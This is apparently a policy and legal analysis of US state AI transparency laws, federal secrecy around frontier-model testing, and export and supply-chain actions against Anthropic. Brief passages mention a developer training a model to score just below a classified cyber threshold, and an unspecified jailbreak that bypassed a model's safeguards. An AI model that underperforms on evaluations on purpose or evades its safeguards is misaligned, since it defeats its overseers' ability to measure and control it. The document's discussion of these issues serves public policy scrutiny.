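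The closest precedent began in 2006, when officials in New Jersey, Maine and several other states tried to find out whether phone companies had given customers' records to the NSA. The federal government sued to stop them. A federal judge declined to block the inquiries in 2007, but in 2008 Congress barred states from investigating communications companies' assistance to intelligence agencies or forcing its disclosure. The judge then ruled for the federal government. No one has tested whether an AI developer could rely on that statute, but the dispute suggests that a federal agency is in a much stronger position when it can cite a specific law than when it relies on secrecy in general.

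California's Act defers to the federal government more than the Constitution requires. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract does not have to involve classified information or even security. The Department of Agriculture could agree with a developer to keep a model's test results confidential, and the developer could then argue that it is not allowed to publish them.

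The developer also helps negotiate the contract, so it could ask for a confidentiality term that limits its own duties under state law. The Justice Department rejected a similar move in 1984, when the Energy Department tried to use its own orders to avoid waste rules. The word "strictly" should confine the California clause to cases where the company can't obey both the contract and the Act. A term covering a military version of a model would not excuse the developer from reporting on the civilian version. No court appears to have interpreted the clause.

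### A developer that redacts its cyber evaluation

A hypothetical company has $600 million in annual revenue and a model trained above the 10²⁶ threshold. In testing, the model works alone and uses two unpatched software flaws to break into a copy of a power company's network in 12 of 40 attempts. This result crosses the company's own threshold for catastrophic cyber risk. When the company releases the model in February 2027, it redacts the whole cyber section of its transparency report and writes "national security" beside it.

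The company is a large frontier developer in all three states. The laws require only a summary, so it does not have to publish the full test record and could have left out the technical steps without redacting them. Withholding the two flaws is easy to justify, since an attacker could use them immediately. Withholding the success rate is less clearly justified, because the figure would not show anyone how to break into a network, though a foreign intelligence service might conclude from it that the model is worth stealing.

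The company would find it hardest to justify hiding the fact that the model crossed the threshold, because readers need that result most and it does not reveal a method. If the company also calls the model safe elsewhere in the report, it may breach the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

Writing only "national security" beside the gap is also not enough. The company could explain that it removed a description of unfixed flaws in power-network software because attackers could use it. That would tell readers what kind of information was missing without helping anyone exploit the flaws. The company must keep the original for five years.

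In 2027 no state official would automatically see that original. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask for it. The California or New York Attorney General could sue over a report that did not comply, and would probably seek the original as evidence. A judge would then have to decide what "necessary" means. A first penalty could not exceed $1 million, about 0.17% of the company's annual revenue, so the company might worry more about the publicity than the fine.

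The answer would change if a federal agency had classified the results. The company should then be able to name the agency and say whether the classification covers all or only part of the evaluation. If the case went to court, the federal government could claim the state secrets privilege.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Congress could override the state laws without using a security label, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

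President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, so a company that stops publishing because of the order would still be breaking California law.

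Federal pressure can still weaken or block state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued but before a judge ruled. In Utah, a bill on frontier models died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

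The main proposal in Congress has changed since June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core subjects of all three state laws. According to a summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would instead impose federal duties, including risk-management frameworks and independent audits.

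In November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the revised bill's chances in Congress, though Trump could veto it.

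Industry still wants uniform rules. In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. That objection is weaker against these three laws because they exempt smaller companies from the main duties and share most of their wording.

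Under Trahan's approach, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state law might require more disclosure than the federal bill but also allow broader redactions, which a comparison of disclosure duties alone would miss.

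## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The federal government's process for testing frontier models before release requires no public report, whereas state laws require large developers to publish one, though they may redact parts of it. President Trump started the federal process with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order makes one part of the process classified, and officials have kept nearly all the rest private, including a seven-page document that sets out the rules.

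### What the order classifies

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to do two things within 60 days, by 1 August.

They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of tests of AI models' ability to do advanced cyber tasks, and set the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and other officials. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

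The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. This is meant to let organizations such as banks and power companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get access to it.

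The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later still, although people often describe this as a 30-day review before release. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 March, to a few banks on 31 March and to everyone in May.

The order uses the word "classified" once, for the benchmark, and never for the framework. It requires confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for the government's access to a model, but those rules protect the developer's property from leaks and do not make the framework secret. An official still has to classify the benchmark under Executive Order 13526, because describing it as classified does not make it so.

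### How voluntary the framework is

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic suspend two models.

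A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the 30-day window replaced a planned 90 days. It warns that the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks closer scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite risk, that major developers may decline to take part and leave gaps. Both could be right, since a company that sells to federal agencies has a lot to lose by refusing, while a foreign developer may have very little.

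The research service also notes that if the government collects details of the most capable models in its own systems, those systems become a more attractive target for hackers.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The federal government already had a body that tested AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

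The centre used to publish some of its results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering hacking, biology and software development. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models and were easier to hijack. These reports described how the models had performed without giving readers a usable attack.

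In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The Hindustan Times also carried the report, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said that the officials included Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, and that the centre was still testing models internally. They also said that the White House had earlier made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

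Executive Order 14409 does not tell the centre to stop publishing. It does not mention the centre, though it requires the departments to consult the director of the centre's parent institute. The Journal did not report that anyone had classified the assessments. By its account, officials used their ordinary authority over a government office, which they can do without finding that publication would cause harm.

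They could end publication with just an instruction because the centre had published its reports as a practice, without any legal duty to do so. The Congressional Research Service explains that earlier agreements between the centre's parent institute and Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

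In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a related story, in which a White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

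Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Others argued that the move could bring more prominence and money to the centre, which has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Neither report gives an example of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders could not detect such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

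The government still publishes some material on AI safety, such as the joint guidance on AI incidents that agencies issued in October. But guidance on handling incidents need not include any particular model's test results.

### Who has seen the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, and told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) also distinguished at the time between the benchmarks and thresholds, which were classified, and the framework, which was neither classified nor public.

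The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only companies in the process would get the details.

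It is less clear whether the companies saw a finished document. Forlini (2026) wrote that the companies had come to review the current draft, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and said the document was still evolving. This matters because, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency can often withhold a draft but has more trouble withholding rules it has adopted.

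Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Nolan's source said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

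If this account is accurate, the framework differs from the order, which sets a measurable test of whether a model's cyber capabilities exceed a threshold and does not distinguish between open and closed models. A very capable open model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

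Nolan also reports that the government told companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access to it. She takes the employees to be the developer's own staff. Many proposals for AI rules leave out internal deployment, in which a developer uses an unreleased model in its own work, so limiting staff access could be one of the framework's most useful parts. The order contains no such limit, and the public cannot check whether the framework does.

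### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and records of which companies were taking part. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the same executive order created.

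The group also asked the agencies to expedite its request. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), only the Cyber Director's office answered that part of the request on time. It wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

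Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September and asked for an injunction that would make the agencies release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group sought the procedures, the terms and the names of participants, and stressed that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmark and its thresholds.

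The first records came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy that were almost entirely greyed out. They disclosed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. The four agencies answered the narrower version on 30 October, in a letter and index that the group has posted online. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the index:

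| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (privileged) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, offered as the record of the legal authority | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

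Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

#### Whether the exemptions fit

The government treats the framework as classified by claiming Exemption 1, but one of its officials spoke of it as unclassified in August. The discrepancy could be innocent. The official may have spoken loosely, the document may contain one classified paragraph about the threshold, or officials may have classified it after the request arrived.

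Each explanation raises questions that the government could answer without revealing any secret. The government could say who classified the framework and when. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, the government could also say whether everyone from the companies who learned its contents had a clearance. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, which matches none of the three classification levels, and the agencies should be able to name the level they mean.

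The claim that no part of the framework can be separated and released is also hard to accept. The published order already describes the framework's main functions, and releasing a passage that repeats the order could hardly damage national security. A judge could check the claim in a few minutes by reading the seven pages in private.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote themselves do not seem to be information of that kind. The messages about trusted partners fit somewhat better, because the government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. But a customer list does not describe a cyber threat either, and Exemption 4 seems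 a more natural ground for withholding it.

Exemption 5 could be the most useful to the government. Among its privileges, the letter cites those for internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the President. The deliberation privilege mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision. Judge Engelmayer rejected a similar claim over the boat-strike memo because the government had adopted the memo as working law. Protect Democracy could argue that a framework the White House called complete is no longer advice. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law. The New York judge's ruling also does not bind the court in Washington.

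The privilege for presidential communications can protect final documents too, and Engelmayer had not decided how it applied to his case. The privilege can cover a presidential communication in an agency's files, although Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that the agencies implementing the order have no executive privilege. But the privilege is meant to let a president receive frank advice in confidence, and that purpose fits poorly with rules that officials went through with a group of companies.

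The May draft order barely answers the request for the framework's legal authority. Trump's final order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no specific statute. This may not matter much if the scheme is purely voluntary, because the government needs little authority to test a product that its owner has offered. It would need much more to punish a company for refusing, so the lack of a clear answer matters most to developers who doubt that they can refuse.

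The document may be obtainable without a ruling. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says Cairncross is leaving and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will replace him. She could support the framework's release, although someone would first have to declassify any properly classified parts.

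### GOLD EAGLE and the law it depends on

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If ten companies scan the same program, they may all report the same flaw while other programs go unchecked. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which to fix first. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July.

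The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, later launched a reporting tool under the same name. Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how the tool takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets the agency's standards opens a case in its existing system for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the software's maker agree on a repair before the flaw becomes public. Taking part is voluntary, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

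The government has not disclosed who runs the programme or on what terms companies join. Temporary secrecy about unrepaired flaws is easy to defend, but it does not explain these omissions. At the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

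The index in the lawsuit lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, although the request asked for any that officials had given to companies. The terms may be in files that nobody searched, or there may be no written terms for the lawsuit to produce.

*White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the White House said it was using existing federal authorities and resources. The only statute officials have linked to the programme is the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and exempts that information from FOIA. These protections make companies more willing to join a clearinghouse but, as Protect Democracy correctly points out, do not authorise anyone to set one up. A senior official said at the launch that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

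Congress has renewed the 2015 law only for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, was renewed about six weeks later and then ran until 30 September 2026. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September 2026, Congress had not extended it again. The Senate had passed a stopgap budget that would extend the law to 11 December, and the group expected the House to approve it that week. The House had also put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had none, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, was holding out for unrelated changes.

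A company that shared information after 30 September should therefore check whether the stopgap became law and whether Congress has acted since. The government's use of the 2015 law in its October letter does not establish that this information is protected, because the law still protects information that companies shared before it expired.

### The case for secrecy

Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but gives a good reason for classifying the benchmark. An adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer who knew them could also train its model to score just below the threshold.

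Several other critics also accept some secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, and other groups wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

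The White House's public defence has been brief. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports its argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could involve classified information. Officials could make a stronger case for withholding some of the records. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies hold a dangerous model before its release, and some of those companies may protect it less well than the developer does. A description of the secure environment where the government keeps models could help an insider defeat it. These are reasons to redact the names and security details, but the rest of the document could still be released.

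Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the broader policy in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that it makes sense to leave out open models because anyone can modify them once they are public. A federal test could then be out of date within days while users still believed the government had approved the model. He also thinks mandatory testing would favour large companies, which can withstand the delay. But he wants the administration to publish the categories of capability that would attract federal interest, without the details of the benchmark.

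### Objections from smaller and open-source developers

A small developer that was not at the White House on 4 August does not know whether the framework would cover its next model. It cannot plan a launch around a possible 30-day review or prepare the secure environment that the framework reportedly requires, while competitors who attended can do both. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source software developers have no visible way to become trusted partners. That could put them at a disadvantage, since a trusted partner can repair its software with a model that others cannot yet use.

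Nolan found that developers of open models disagree about whether being left out of the framework helps them. Some expect to benefit because they will face fewer obstacles than the leading companies they are trying to catch. Others worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open models are also unsure whether they could submit one for testing. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that, by Nolan's account, worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would probably not have covered those anyway.

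Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". No public evidence shows that the government has blocked a model under the framework, and the order expressly rejects licensing. Publishing the text would be the easiest way to answer him, because readers could see what happens to a developer that declines.

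### What was never a public duty

| Item | What officials have done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | The order calls for a classified process | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Described it as unclassified in August, claimed Exemption 1 in October | Disputed |
| Names of trusted partners | Sent them to developers, withheld them from the public | Disputed |
| The testing centre's reports since June | Reportedly told the centre to stop publishing | Unpublished |
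| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | Listed no such record in the index | Unpublished or unwritten |
| Developers' duty to submit models | The order disclaims one | Never required |
| Government's duty to publish test results | Neither the order nor the earlier agreements created one | Never required |

If Protect Democracy wins everything it has asked for, the public will learn the rules of the testing process, but developers still won't have to submit models and agencies still won't have to publish results. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the GAO, Congress's audit office. FOIA covers the testing criteria and results like any other records, and agencies have to justify each refusal, so her further claim that nobody can use FOIA to get them is too strong.

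The framework also does not replace developers' duties under state law. Once New York's law takes effect, a large developer that gives the NSA a covered model will have to produce the same transparency report under New York and California law as one that does not. It cannot leave out its own test results merely because the government has also tested the model.

California's exception for conflicting federal contract terms could let developers avoid publishing their own findings about a model's cyber capabilities. If companies join the framework by signing an agreement that forbids them to discuss those capabilities, a developer could argue that the exception applies. California officials cannot judge how likely that is without reading the agreement.

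## Export controls and supply-chain designations used against AI developers

On paper, a developer can decline to join the federal testing framework, but the government has other security powers that a company cannot refuse. In 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to cut off two of the company's models. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, excluded Anthropic's products as a supply-chain risk. In both cases the security label exempted the government itself from duties such as consulting the public or hearing the company before acting.

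### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for ordinary customers, and requests that triggered its safeguards went to an older model (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to invited organisations that would use it to find flaws in software. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through this programme, according to Fortune (2026).

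Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and described it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), published by News Times. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

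Protect Democracy, citing a lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers, told a court that the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but no deadline, so the figure may come only from that lawsuit.

Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models. But as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

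Export law is poorly suited to this kind of danger because its controls apply to foreign countries and foreign nationals, while an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have left Fable 5 available to every American. Rozenshtein points out that the order might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

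On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. By September, nobody had published the list of approved organisations or the criteria for joining it.

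### Competing accounts of the reason

The government has not published its reasons, so the explanations come from Anthropic, a former official and people the press does not name.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

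Rozenshtein reports a graver account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

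The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) traces this to the Wall Street Journal and Semafor, by way of Forbes. They reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. The article also relays SiliconANGLE's theory that the concern came from Britain, where an official at the UK's AI institute had said that his team was making "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would defeat the safeguards broadly. News Anyway is a weak source for either theory, and its 24 June report that Fable 5 was already back conflicts with Fortune's report three days later.

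Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel the company from the Pentagon.

Anthropic and Sacks agree that somebody got past a safeguard, but disagree about what the model could then do. Anthropic's argument that the flaws were minor is weaker than its comparison with GPT-5.5, because a technique that works on harmless code may also work on a power company's code. If a rival model does the same work without a jailbreak, blocking Fable 5 protects very little. Testing the two models side by side would show who is right. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had done such tests, and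 whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for dual-use technology. The department usually does this by publishing a regulation that applies to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

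The four House members understood that the department had relied on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order, however, covered the whole world, including allies. The department could argue that a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in Canada. That would justify careful customer checks, but it is a weak reason to treat every foreign user as a likely front for military intelligence.

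The order also depended on treating use of a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, the law treats the designs as having gone to France.

Rozenshtein applies this rule to three things the government might want to control. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. A customer who types questions into Fable 5 receives the model's answers but not its weights. Those answers might count as technology if they contain what someone needs to build a hacking tool, though most do not. Access is the hardest case, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners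 who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, evidently because its supporters thought existing law did not fully cover it.

### What the export statute switches off

People who challenge a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The export statute exempts the Commerce Department's export-control work from most of that Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The department does not have to give notice of a new control, invite comments on it, or follow the Act's rules for hearings. The exemption also covers the Act's chapter on court review, which lets judges set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has not properly explained.

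The exemption goes further than the Act's own military and foreign affairs exception, which leaves court review in place. The exemption does not mention the Freedom of Information Act, but another section of the export statute keeps licence applications and decisions confidential.

The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute sets for identifying an "emerging technology". If that process applied, the department could not avoid it by citing its exemption from a different law.

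A company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as that the government is punishing it for its opinions. It can also argue that the Commerce Department acted entirely outside its powers, but that argument is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer challenged export restrictions the department had imposed over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that ordinary judicial review was unavailable and that the company would have to show an extreme and obvious legal error, and it refused to suspend the restrictions.

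### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June 2026 over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asks in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the situation.

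Legion asked the court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the export statute, partly because no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. But a military-intelligence letter can cover any item subject to the export rules, including items with no special classification. Legion's stronger argument was that using a model remotely is not an export. Even on that argument, it would have had to persuade a judge that the department's contrary view was obviously wrong, though no court had decided the question.

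No court has ruled on the order, because the government lifted it a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No ruling therefore prevents the department from sending a similar letter to another developer. Short orders are hard to challenge because they may end before a judge can rule.

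### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

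On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also made the contradictory threat that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes.

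| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to disrupt its function |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
| Company's chance to respond first | None required by the statute | 30 days after notice, unless the agency finds an urgent national security interest |
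| Notice to Congress | Required | Required |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice |
| Ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

An agency that wants to bar a supplier from federal contracts must normally notify the supplier and let it contest the facts first. Both statutes let the government move faster. In urgent cases, the 2018 law lets an agency act before the company has responded, but the agency must give it a chance to respond as soon as practicable. The 2010 law also lets the Secretary withhold the basis for an exclusion, and if he does, the company cannot bring a bid protest, the usual way to contest a lost contract.

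On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the use of the 2018 law, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The company's brief, published by Courthouse News (2026), shows that it received the determination only ten days later.

### Why two courts disagreed

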